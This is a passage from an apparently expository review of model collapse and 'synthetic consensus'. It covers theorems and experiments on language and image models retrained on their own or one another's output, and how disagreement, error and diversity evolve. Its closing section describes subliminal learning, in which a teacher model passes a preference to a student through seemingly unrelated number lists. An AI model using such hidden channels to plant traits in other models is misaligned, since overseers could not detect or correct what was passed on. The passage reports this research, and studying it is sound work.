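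Suppose model A's real sources all say that the footbridge opened in 1932, and model B's all say 1912. Write A and B for the probabilities that the two models assign to 1912, which start at 0 and 1. With λ = 1, each training set is half the developer's own real pages and half the other model's output, so the models settle where

A = (0 + B)/2 and B = (1 + A)/2

The solution is A = 1/3 and B = 2/3. Both probabilities first jump to 1/2, then separate to 1/4 and 3/4, then move to 3/8 and 5/8, halving their distance from the solution each time. For other values of λ, the gap between the models settles at 1/(1 + 2λ). With nine synthetic pages for each real one, the models would give 1912 with probabilities of 47% and 53%.

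If 1932 is correct, exchange at λ = 1 makes A wrong a third of the time, although its own sources were always right. B becomes right a third of the time, so average accuracy stays at 50%. If 0 and 1 were instead two measurements of a quantity whose true value is 1/2, the exchange would reduce both models' errors from 1/2 to 1/6. Disagreement falls by the same amount in both cases.

#### When the models settle

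The footbridge models settle because each passes on only half of any disturbance that reaches it. For other kinds of model, Wei and colleagues define an amplification factor:

βᵢ = λᵢMᵢ / (αᵢ + λᵢ(αᵢ − Lᵢεᵢ))

α is the sharpness of the fit around the best settings, and L is how much that sharpness depends on the data, as in Bertrand and colleagues' condition for a single model. Here ε is the largest distance between a model's real data and the output of any model it learns from. M measures how strongly a small change in a source model affects the training of a model that learns from it. βᵢ is an upper bound on the factor by which a small disturbance is multiplied as it passes through model i.

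Multiplying each βᵢ by the weights wᵢⱼ gives a matrix D. A fixed point is a set of settings that retraining leaves unchanged. If the spectral radius of D is below 1 and every αᵢ exceeds Lᵢεᵢ, models that start close enough to a fixed point converge to it. In a related result for two models, *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) shows that both converge if each update includes enough real data.

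For models that only estimate an average, βᵢ equals the synthetic share, λᵢ/(1 + λᵢ). It is always below 1, so these models settle whatever the graph, as long as each keeps some real data. The graph matters more when some models magnify disturbances. Wei and colleagues calculated an example with four models, one of which had 1.8 times the usual effect on any model that used its output, including itself. On its own, this model becomes unstable once its synthetic share exceeds 1/1.8, or 56%. When all four models draw evenly on each other's output, the average effect is 1.2 times the usual, and the limit rises to 83%. The test based on D guarantees stability only up to 56% in both cases.

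The guarantee also does not apply if the product of βᵢwᵢⱼ around any feedback loop in the graph is 1 or more, because the spectral radius of D is then at least 1. Smaller products do not ensure stability, since the effects of many weak loops can add up. In the evenly mixed group, the strongest loop has an average factor of 0.225 per step, but the spectral radius of D is 0.9.

The theorem has two gaps that matter for synthetic consensus. It assumes that a fixed point exists, and it leaves out sampling error, so a group in its setting cannot wander as the ten models did.

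#### How much disagreement remains

At a fixed point, let dᵢ be the average of model i's real data and fᵢ the average of its output. If the models reproduce their training mixtures exactly and share the same λ, then

fᵢ + λ(fᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼfⱼ) = dᵢ

The expression in brackets is the difference between a model's output and the average output of its sources. For certain patterns of disagreement, this difference is the same multiple μ of every model's deviation from the group average. Exchange then divides the disagreement by 1 + λμ. The smallest such multiple is μ₂, which mathematicians call the algebraic connectivity of the graph. If every pair of models takes equal shares from each other, Wei and colleagues proved that

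variance between models ≤ variance between their real data / (1 + λμ₂)²

The two footbridge models have μ₂ = 2, because each learns only from a model that deviates equally far in the opposite direction. With λ = 1, the bound is a ninth of the original variance, which matches the gap between the models shrinking from 1 to 1/3. In a group that mixes evenly, the sources' average is the group average, so μ₂ = 1. At λ = 9, the differences between such models are a tenth of the differences between their real data.

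When a group of models is poorly connected, communities within it can converge internally while still differing from each other. Suppose ten models form two language communities of five, and each model takes 99% of its synthetic data evenly from its own community and 1% from the other. The difference between the communities then has μ = 0.02, and at λ = 9 it keeps 85% of its original size, while differences within each community still shrink to a tenth. A researcher who tested only one community would find its models nearly unanimous on claims that the other community's models reject.

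The paper's general bound, which covers graphs with unequal exchange, is much weaker. It is always at least twice the variance between the real datasets, so it cannot show that diversity falls, and diversity can rise. Suppose one model out of ten has real data with a value of 1, the others have 0, and λ = 9. If four of the others take all their synthetic data from the first model and the remaining five use only their own output, the variance between the models rises from 0.09 to 0.21, because five models now have values at or near 1 instead of just one.

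### Loops without real data

Wei and colleagues gave every model its own real data. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) considered graphs in which only some models have real data. They treated real data as another point in the graph, with arrows to the models that use it. In each generation, a model trains only on the newest data from the points with arrows to it.

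Their definition of collapse compares a model's error with the error it would have had after training on the same number of real samples. If the ratio of the two grows without limit over the generations, the model has collapsed. A stable source is any point in the graph with no incoming arrows, which means real data or a model whose developer never retrains it. A retrained model will collapse if no path along the arrows leads to it from a stable source, and so will every model that trains on its output, directly or through others. The remaining models do not collapse.

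In one example, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on a mix of real data and the output of one of the three. All four models collapse, no matter what fixed share of the fourth model's data is real, as long as it is below 100%. The first three receive no real data to correct their errors, and the fourth learns those errors from the output it trains on.

The error can grow slowly. Suppose every model averages 100 draws with a standard deviation of 1, and the fourth model uses 90 real draws and 10 from the loop. The three models in the loop drift together with a variance of 1/300 per generation, so after 300 generations they are typically 1 away from the truth. The fourth model takes on a tenth of that error. With its own sampling error included, its typical error is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for training on real data alone. Its error would take 30,000 generations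 to reach 1. The theorem correctly predicts which models' errors grow without limit, but a developer could retrain the fourth model many times before noticing the growth.

If one of the three models in the loop also used real data, no model would collapse. Wu and colleagues prove this by tracing how much of each model comes from a stable source. If every arrow carries at least 10% of the receiving model's data and the shortest path from the source to a model has two arrows, then at least 1% of that model's estimate comes from the source within two generations. Old errors therefore shrink by at least 1% every two generations, so they cannot build up forever.

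Adding a single arrow can change the result for a whole group. In another example, a model that trained once on real data and is never retrained serves as a stable source for four others. If its developer starts retraining it on the output of one of the four, those two models form a closed loop and all five collapse, including one that still receives real data directly. In simulated linear regressions, the error ratios stayed below 5 without the added arrow, while the largest exceeded 80 after 50 generations with it.

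Wu and colleagues proved their results for linear regression with limited samples, and for a wider class of models, including logistic regression, as the sample size grows. For linear regression, they assume that each arrow carries at least a fixed fraction of a model's data. This assumption excludes a single model that accumulates data, because each new batch's share of the data falls towards zero. The π²/6 bound for accumulated data therefore still holds.

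Their definition of collapse also leaves out some cases of synthetic consensus. A frozen model keeps the errors from its original training. If such a model gave 1912 for the footbridge and all the others learned the year from it, the group could settle permanently on 1912. None of the models would count as collapsed, because their error would have stopped growing.

#### When a frozen model does not help

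*Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) studies a text model and an image model that train each other. The text model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of texts, and the image model has a Gaussian distribution of images for each text. To update the text model, the developer samples N texts, generates an image from each, and calculates how likely each text is to have produced each image. The average of these probabilities becomes the new text model.

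Gao and Li proved that even when the image model is frozen, the text model's diversity almost always falls to zero, unless the images are equally likely under every text. This is compatible with the result that frozen models are stable sources, because the frozen image model contains no information about how common each text should be. The text model takes those frequencies only from its own earlier samples, so it is a closed loop in this respect.

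If every image clearly identifies its text, each update multiplies the expected diversity of the texts by 1 − 1/N, as in the drift of a single model. Less distinctive images slow the loss. When both models retrain, the images for each text become more alike, which makes the texts easier to identify and speeds up the loss. Gao and Li also proved that adding random outside texts and images from users keeps diversity above a positive minimum.

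### DeGroot's model of opinion averaging

The three sets of theorems seem to conflict. Exchange between models removes bias in one, produces permanent compromises in another, and ruins a model well supplied with data in the third. Much of the apparent conflict comes from their different assumptions.

| Work | Who has real data after the start | Sampling error | What the theorems measure |
|---|---|---|---|
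| Vu and colleagues | Every developer reuses its original data, which all follow one truth | Included | Bias and variance of each model, and whether expected settings coincide |
| Wei and colleagues | Every model, but the datasets can conflict | Left out | Whether the models settle, and how far apart |
| Wu and colleagues | Only models with an arrow from a real source | Included | Whether error grows without limit compared with training on real data |

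A much older model helps to connect them. In 1974 Morris DeGroot described a group of people who repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of the group's opinions. In the notation of *Test-time Collective Prediction* (2021), person i's next belief is

pᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ τᵢⱼ pⱼ(t)

where τᵢⱼ is i's trust in j, and each person's trust adds up to one. According to *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019), the group reaches consensus if and only if there is someone whose opinion eventually reaches everyone, directly or through others. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) explains the weights with a random walk. A walker repeatedly moves from one person to another, choosing each next person in proportion to the current person's trust. The long-run probability of finding the walker at someone is that person's influence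 on the consensus.

For models that estimate an average, retraining follows the same rule apart from sampling error, with the data weights wᵢⱼ in place of trust. Real data act like a person who trusts only their own opinion. If there is one such person and everyone hears from them, the walk always ends there, and the whole group converges on that opinion. This is how exchange removes bias when all real data follow one truth. Two such people with different opinions never agree, and everyone who hears from both settles in between, as the footbridge models did at 1/3 and 2/3. A closed loop of models also keeps its own estimate, whatever the real data contain, and passes it on to any model trained on its output.

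DeGroot's model is deterministic, as *Random walks and diffusion on networks* (2016) notes, so a group that has reached consensus stays where it is. Finite training samples add a new error in each generation, which makes the consensus wander. If πᵢ is model i's influence and V is the variance of each model's sampling error, the change in the consensus per generation has a variance of V × (π₁² + π₂² + …). For ten equally influential models, this is V/10, the figure from the first example. If every developer instead takes half its data from one dominant model and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, the sum of squares is 0.28, and the group would typically be 1 away from the truth after 360 generations instead of 1,000.

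DeGroot's rule is less useful for models that talk to each other without retraining. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models in a network reached agreement, but DeGroot's rule predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against with only 32% accuracy, about the same as random guessing.

### Shared bias and missing evidence

Averaging alone makes models more alike without adding new content. If the models in Wei and colleagues' framework learn their training mixtures exactly, each ends up with a weighted average of the real datasets. A year that appears in none of those datasets then has zero probability in every model. Models can agree on unsupported content only if they share a bias or if their anchor to real data is weak or missing, which lets inventions and random errors persist.

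If the ten models with 10% fresh real data share a bias, so that each model's output averages 0.05 too high, their common value x settles where x = 0.9(x + 0.05), which gives x = 0.45. This is about six times the typical random error of 0.07, yet the models still lie only about 0.1 from their common value. Using a hundred models instead of ten would reduce the random error but leave the 0.45 unchanged. If half the models erred upwards and half downwards by the same amount, the biases would cancel in the pool. With no real data, the shared bias would move the group by 0.05 in every generation, so the group would be 1 away from the truth after 20 generations instead of 1,000.

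A missing anchor is easy to overlook because a training set can be mostly real data and still contain none about a particular claim. A developer might use 90% human writing without including any human-written page that gives the footbridge's opening year. All the data on that year would then be synthetic, and models that copy it from each other would form a closed loop, even if real data keep them accurate on almost everything else.

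## Experiments that retrain one model on its own output

The theorems on drift and sharpening treat a model as a list of frequencies or a bell curve. Neural networks also make errors that these simplified models leave out, such as endless repetition or odd patterns in images. Researchers have therefore retrained neural networks on their own output. Most of these experiments followed a single line of models. The best-known ones date from 2023 and 2024 and used networks far smaller than the commercial models of those years.

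### Fine-tuning on a predecessor's text

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million adjustable settings. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they split the same articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations became the next model's training set, and they repeated the process through generation nine, in five separate runs. One version of the experiment followed the replace rule, and another kept a random 10% of the original text in every training set.

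The paper measures perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 30 means the model predicts the next token about as well as a blind guess among 30 options, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. For the replace rule, the paper reports a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 34. However that range is interpreted, the later models still predicted Wikipedia better than a model without fine-tuning. When training kept 10% of the original text, they became only slightly worse.

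Individual samples deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with churches, while generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers used the first model to score the output of later ones, they found that later generations wrote more text that it rated as highly probable, but also more text that it would almost never have produced. The improbable text matters for synthetic consensus because these networks kept adding content that had no source, which drift alone cannot do.

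Two design choices probably had opposite effects. The researchers generated text by beam search, keeping the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing at random. This favours common content, much as a low temperature does. But every continuation followed a real passage, so real articles set the topics in all generations. Perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repetition, so repeated phrases did not cause the decline. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) changed one symbol in the paper's theory, which does not affect these results.

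Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety instead of accuracy. They trained six generations of a larger model, OPT-350M, on three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories from short prompts. Each generation started from a new copy of the pretrained model, and from the second onward, each trained only on its predecessor's output. For each measure, the table gives scores for text written by people, by the first model and by the sixth. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more variety.

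| Task | Distinct three-word sequences | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Much of the loss of variety came before the loop began. The first model learned from human stories, but its share of distinct sequences was 26 percentage points below theirs, and the next five generations lost only another 6 points. Guo and colleagues concluded that creative tasks lose variety fastest, which is true of sentence structure but not of distinct sequences. Between the first and sixth models, the share of distinct sequences fell by 13% for stories and 39% for abstracts. The tasks also used different temperatures, from 0.3 for summaries to 0.7 for stories,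 so the amount of sharpening differed.

Guo and colleagues found that variety of meaning hardly changed. They measured it with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together. But each output answered a different prompt, and the different topics alone would keep this score high. For example, a model could give every footbridge the same opening year and the score would barely change.

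In a further test on stories, the researchers added new human text to every training set, so that about a fifth of each set was human-written. This slowed the decline only slightly, and filtering out ungrammatical synthetic text made the decline worse.

### Image quality and variety

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of image model from scratch in every generation. StyleGAN2 learned from 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, learned from 60,000 handwritten digits. The researchers compared three training loops. In the fully synthetic loop, each new model was trained only on generated images. The synthetic augmentation loop also kept the original real images, and the fresh data loop added new real images in every generation.

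"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" measured quality as the fraction of generated images that lay close to real ones, and variety as the fraction of real images that lay close to generated ones. It used the Fréchet inception distance to measure the overall difference between the two sets. It called a loop Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, if the expected distance from the real data grows over the generations.

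In the fully synthetic loop, quality and variety both fell within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces generated by the first model became stronger with each generation. Generated digits were illegible by generation 10.

These results came from unbiased sampling. In practice, developers often generate images close to the most typical ones because they look better. Alemohammad and colleagues found that quality could then hold steady or rise, but variety fell faster than with unbiased sampling. The digits stayed legible through generation 10 but converged towards a single version of each digit. Someone who inspected the images one at a time would have seen nothing wrong, although the overall distance from the real data was still growing.

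Keeping the real images in the training data slowed the decline. In the augmentation loop for faces, each model trained on all 70,000 photographs plus 70,000 images from each earlier model. The distance between generated and real faces still rose over six generations, and quality and variety fell.

Fresh data had a stronger effect. When each generation of the digit model was trained on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones, its error settled at the same level whether the first model was trained on 2,000 or 3,000 real digits. In simulations with Gaussians, adding a moderate amount of synthetic data gave better results than fresh data alone, because the synthetic data contained information from real samples in earlier generations. Too much synthetic data did harm if the sampling was biased toward typical output, and the stronger the bias, the less synthetic data it took to do harm.

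### Correct answers with less and less variety

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, used logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a program can check exactly, whereas the quality of text and images is scored approximately. All 10,000 expressions in their original dataset evaluated to True, so they counted a generated expression as correct if it was well formed and evaluated to True. In each of 50 generations, they trained a language model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch and sampled 10,000 expressions from it at a temperature of 0.8. They measured variety as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, relative to the expressions' length.

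The first model's output was about 80% correct. Correctness then rose under every rule for building the training set, and under the replace rule it reached 100% by generation 6. The sharpening formula predicts a similar rise, from 80% to 98.6% in five generations at τ = 0.8. The match may be partly luck, because the program applies temperature to single tokens, not whole expressions.

When Briesch and colleagues started from expressions that were all False, the first model produced about 20% True ones, and later generations eliminated those instead. In both cases, the loop reinforced whichever kind of expression was most common in the first model's output rather than learning logic.

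Meanwhile, variety fell, reaching zero under the replace rule in generation 39, when all 10,000 samples were the same expression. Replacing only a tenth of the training set each generation, without fresh data, reduced variety by 68% over the 50 generations. Variety fell by 30% with a fixed-size set drawn equally from the original data and every earlier model, which is close to the subsample rule. It fell by 22% when the set grew and 10% of the added data was fresh real data.

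Counting duplicates would have detected the loss of variety late. Under the replace rule, the number of distinct expressions stayed stable until about generation 10, even though the expressions were already becoming much more alike. The number then dropped to around 400 by generation 15 and below 10 by generation 21. The main results come from one run for each rule, although variety also fell in five shorter runs under the replace rule.

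### Whether collapse is a realistic prospect

Several of these papers predicted that collapse would be hard to avoid. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that most earlier experiments had discarded the real data. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 9 million to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each generation started from an untrained network. For the smallest model, the published losses correspond to a perplexity of 6.2 in the first generation. Under the replace rule, perplexity rose to 10.9 by generation 4 and 18 by generation 10. Under the accumulate rule, it was 5.7 in generation 4, slightly better than at the start.

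Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 made the contrast extreme. Perplexity reached about 19,000 by generation 10 under replace, but was still 5.8 in generation 4 under accumulate. The size of the training set doesn't explain the difference, because perplexity still rose to 8.8 by generation 4 with a purely synthetic set enlarged to match the accumulated one. Longer training may explain some of the small improvement under accumulate, since a larger dataset also meant more training steps.

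The text runs with accumulated data were short, with published samples only up to generation 5. The "real" stories were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that models can stay close to a fixed original dataset, whether people or models produced it.

Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, on photographs of celebrities. When synthetic data was added to the earlier data, the error still rose, though much more slowly than when it replaced the earlier data, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated faces. The model could still represent glasses, since it could reconstruct a photograph of someone wearing them, but it rarely produced them unprompted. For models that generate the shapes of drug molecules, the error stayed roughly constant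 over eight generations of accumulated data.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the subsample rule on Gaussians, density estimates and fine-tuned language models. They found that the error rose slowly, without the rapid deterioration they saw under the replace rule.

#### The warning about 1% synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They analysed linear regression on a mixture of real examples and examples from a source with slightly wrong weights. When there are many more examples than features, the error on real data is approximately

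σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of features, σ² the noise in the data, p the synthetic share and c² the squared error of the synthetic source. The fitted weights are a mixture of the right and wrong ones, so the model takes on a fraction p of the source's error, and squaring this gives p²c². More data shrinks the first term but not p²c², so adding data eventually stops helping. Dohmatob and colleagues call this plateau strong model collapse.

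The plateau can be very low. At p = 1%, the second term is c²/10,000. If σ² and c² both equal 1, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples per feature, and adding more data beyond that can at most halve the error. At p = 10%, the terms are equal at 100 examples per feature. Ott gives the figure as 0.1% instead of 1%, but neither is a threshold, because the formula produces a plateau at any fixed share above zero.

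This result is compatible with the bound for accumulated data. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a mixed dataset with an entirely real one of the same size, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare later models with the first one, which had less data. A model trained on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic documents could be better than one trained on the 1,000 real documents alone and worse than one trained on 2,000 real documents. The two papers also make different assumptions about the synthetic source. Dohmatob and colleagues keep its error fixed as the amount of data changes. In the linear regressions of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the source is itself a fitted model, which becomes more accurate as the batches grow.

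Experiments support the formula only in part. Small networks that learned to recognise digits reached a plateau. For GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, synthetic text slowed the gains from additional data, but the experiments did not show the predicted plateau. Larger GPT-2 models did better than smaller ones on synthetic stories up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion.

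#### Definitions and results

Schaeffer and colleagues identified eight definitions, and many of these disagreements depend on which one a researcher uses. The table shows how experiments that kept or added real data do on three tests.

| Experiment | Does error rise at all? | Does it keep rising? | Does variety fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, stories | No | No | Not measured |
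| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, faces | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Alemohammad and colleagues, faces | Yes | No, it levels off | Yes |
| Briesch and colleagues, logical expressions | Only in the first generation | No | Yes |

One row shows collapse if the term means steadily rising error, and three rows do if it means lost variety. The disagreement in the third row is over the definition, since Alemohammad and colleagues counted any growing error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit.

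In the first two rows, the rule was the same, but the error stayed low for stories and rose for faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not determine why. They also cite an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a different image model deteriorated quickly on accumulated data, but this seems to have happened only when each generation added twice as many synthetic images as the dataset already held. The newest batch then always makes up two-thirds of the data, so a consistent bias adds the same amount of error each generation. When all batches are the same size, it adds less each time.

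Researchers also disagree about whether fresh data can stop the decline in variety or only slow it. Briesch and colleagues expected variety to reach zero eventually under all their rules. But when a quarter of the additions were fresh, variety fell by only 11% in 50 generations. The theory for a constant share of real data predicts that such a decline will level off. Alemohammad and colleagues saw this happen in their digit models, though over fewer than 20 generations.

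### Remedies reported in 2026

Caswell (2026) reported in *The internet is full of AI slop* on research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. The bound on accumulated error for a constant share of real data partly supports this claim, but at 1% real data it still allows about 100 times the error that one generation introduces. The claim is less convincing for variety, since Guo and colleagues found that even when a fifth of the training data was fresh human text, variety declined almost as quickly.

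Another proposal changes the training objective rather than the data. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that introduced Truncated Cross-Entropy, an objective that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts with high confidence. The usual signs of collapse still appeared, but only at a synthetic share more than 2.3 times as high as without it.

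In the footbridge example, a model already nearly certain of 1912 would learn little from more pages with that year, which should slow the feedback. But the weight depends on the model's confidence, not on evidence, so more pages with the correct year would have just as little effect on a model nearly certain of 1932.

### Separate lines from the same starting data

The measures in these experiments compare a model's output with either real data or other samples from the same model, so they provide little information about how much two models differ.

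Briesch and colleagues carried out five short runs, each starting from a dataset with equal numbers of True and False expressions and following the replace rule for ten generations. One run moved quickly towards only True expressions and another towards only False ones. A third moved slowly towards True, and the remaining two stayed balanced. Average variety fell, even though two of the runs moved towards opposite extremes. Runs that started with only True expressions moved in the same direction as each other, without any contact between them.

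Researchers have to train several models on each other's output to find out whether this exchange makes the models agree. Vu and colleagues found little work of this kind. The studies they reviewed mostly retrained models on the output of their own earlier versions, and one that used other models' output did not track the long-term effects.

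## Experiments that retrain several models on each other's output

To measure the effect of exchange, researchers need comparison models that retrain without it. Vu and colleagues included runs with and without exchange. They fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained language model on science questions and another on school maths problems. Each model had its own private dataset, and both also trained on a public collection of books.

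In each later generation, the models completed prompts from their private datasets, and all the completions went into a common pool. The researchers then drew 12,500 training examples for each model from the pool and the original real data, and trained the models further. Synthetic text made up 0%, 50% or 100% of these examples. The 0% runs, in which each model saw only its original real data again, served as the comparison group. The researchers used OPT-350m and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The runs with two models lasted 15 generations, or 8 for the largest model.

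### Learning the other model's subject

The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama models when private data and books made up equal parts of the real data. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

| Loss on real data | Start | No exchange | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
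| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Without exchange, each model got worse at the other's subject as it specialised. When half the data was synthetic, each model improved on the other's subject and stayed almost as good at its own. The science model reached a loss of 1.4 on maths, close to the 1.3 of the model trained on the real maths problems. Neural networks can therefore also pass on information from a private dataset through exchange, as the theory for linear regression predicted.

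The pattern held for OPT-350m and the larger Llama models. It also held when Vu and colleagues added a third model with its own set of reasoning questions. Testing each of the three models on the other two models' subjects gives six combinations. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the loss fell in all six when half the data was synthetic and rose in all six when the models didn't exchange data.

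A lower loss means that a model predicts the text of the reference answers better. The loss does not measure how many problems the model solves, so part of the gain may come from learning how the maths dataset lays out its solutions.

The subject of the real data mattered as well as its amount. In runs where the books were the only real data after the start, the maths model's loss on maths rose from 1.2 to 1.9 when half the training data was synthetic, and to 1.8 when all of it was. The real half did not help with maths because none of it was about maths. When real maths problems made up a quarter of the training data, the loss rose only to 1.3. The runs with only books are an example of the missing anchor from the theory.

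### More similar, for better or worse

Vu and colleagues compared the two Llama models by having both complete 200 prompts from each dataset. They turned the completions into sentence embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Similarity between the two models | Start | No exchange | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
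| Science prompts | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Maths prompts | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Book prompts | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

On science and maths, the models became less similar without exchange and more similar with it. On books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even without exchange, because both models kept training on the same books. Half-synthetic data raised it only a little further, to 0.64. Shared data alone can make models more alike, so researchers cannot assume that one of two similar models has learned from the other.

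On maths, the models were about equally similar with half the data synthetic (0.93) and with all of it synthetic (0.94). But their losses were higher with fully synthetic data (1.8 and 1.9) than with half-synthetic data (1.4 and 1.3). In the half-synthetic runs, the science model had moved towards real maths data that it had not been trained on. In the fully synthetic runs, the maths model had lost much of what it had learned.

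Even the rise in similarity has more than one possible cause. With exchange, both models trained on both subjects, while without it each trained on only one. The models might have become just as similar if the developers had swapped their real questions and answers instead. Vu and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from synthetic text and how much from training on the same subjects.

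Three features of the design limit how far the results carry over to commercial models:

- Both models started from the same pretrained model, whereas competing developers usually start from different ones.
- The prompts always came from real datasets, so the subjects could not drift even when all the training data were synthetic.
- Each generation involved little training. The published settings for the 15-generation runs imply about 400 sequences per generation out of the 12,500 available, so 15 of these generations may amount to much less change than 15 commercial updates.

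### Image models with different connections

Wei and colleagues used four different image generators, two diffusion models and two of a related type called flow matching models. The real data came from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on 10,000 images, some real and some generated by the models it learned from.

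The researchers compared four interaction graphs. In the first, each model learned only from its own output. The second and third had the same arrows as each other but different weights. The fourth had shorter feedback loops.

When all the models had the full real dataset, a higher synthetic share reduced image quality under every graph, by an amount that depended on both the arrows and their weights. Shorter loops sometimes limited the damage in these experiments, but could make it worse in simulations with simple clusters of points. Wei and colleagues concluded that the models in the strongest loops matter more than the loops' length.

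In the diversity experiments, the first model had real images of all ten classes. The second had only cats and deer, the third dogs and frogs, and the fourth horses, ships and trucks. A separate network converted each generated image into 512 numbers that describe its visual features. The researchers averaged these numbers for each model and measured diversity as the variance between the four averages.

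Diversity generally fell as the synthetic share rose, and it fell faster in graphs with more connections. Of the two graphs with the same arrows, the one with stronger interaction lost diversity faster. These results agree with the theory.

#### Instability that looks like diversity

Unlike the others, the models that learned only from their own output did not become less diverse as the synthetic share rose. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability. If two models both generate good pictures of cats and one then deteriorates and produces noise, its average features move away from the other's. The measured diversity goes up, although neither model has learned anything new.

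Checking each model against real images helps to tell the two apart, but not always conclusively. A model that learns from others should end up somewhere between its own real data and theirs, but researchers usually can't calculate where, so they can't say exactly how much of the remaining difference is error.

A fall in diversity is just as ambiguous. If the model with only cats and deer learns to generate ships, it becomes more like the others but also covers more of the real dataset. The measure can miss differences between models because it uses averages. A model that alternates between two classes could have the same average features as one that always generates something in between.

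#### The effect of one added arrow

Wu and colleagues tested whether a single arrow can determine what happens to a group of models, as their theorem predicts. They used the two graphs from their regression simulations, which differ by one arrow that makes a frozen model start to retrain. The models were generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers trained them on handwritten digits in one experiment and on CIFAR-10 in another. Each arrow carried 5,000 images per round, for 50 rounds.

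The researchers divided each model's Fréchet inception distance by that of a model trained on real images. With the frozen model, this ratio fell at first and then levelled off. With the added arrow, it rose over the rounds. The pattern was the same on both datasets. The early fall may have occurred because each round continued from the previous round's settings, so the networks had trained for longer.

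The theorem doesn't cover these networks or this measure of error, so the result is evidence that the prediction applies more widely. But the experiment measured only the distance from real images, so the ratios can't show whether the five models in the unstable group deteriorated in the same way or in five different ways.

### A simulated pair of text and image models

Gao and Li simulated the simple models from their theory, with five texts and two-dimensional images, rather than testing neural networks. Because these models are simple, the researchers could run thousands of updates and average the results over 100 runs.

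When Gao and Li updated the image model more often between updates of the text model, up to ten times, the text model lost diversity faster. Images for rare texts lost variety fastest because each update included fewer examples of those texts. According to the formula they derived, images for a text with a 34% probability keep about 33% of their original spread after 1,000 updates, while images for a text with a 6% probability keep about 0.2%. The simulations followed the formula closely until late in the runs.

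Small amounts of outside content prevented complete collapse. For images, one outside image per 1,000 generated ones was enough. For texts, the researchers introduced a new text in about 5% of the steps and gave it 1% to 10% of the total probability.

The outside images preserved variety and also kept the average image close to its starting point, because they came from the original distribution. The new texts protected only diversity, and they did so because they were new. A steady supply of invented texts would have preserved diversity equally well without bringing the model any closer to the truth.

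### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with several models:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
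2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues saw this when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed.

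#### Why a shared starting point matters

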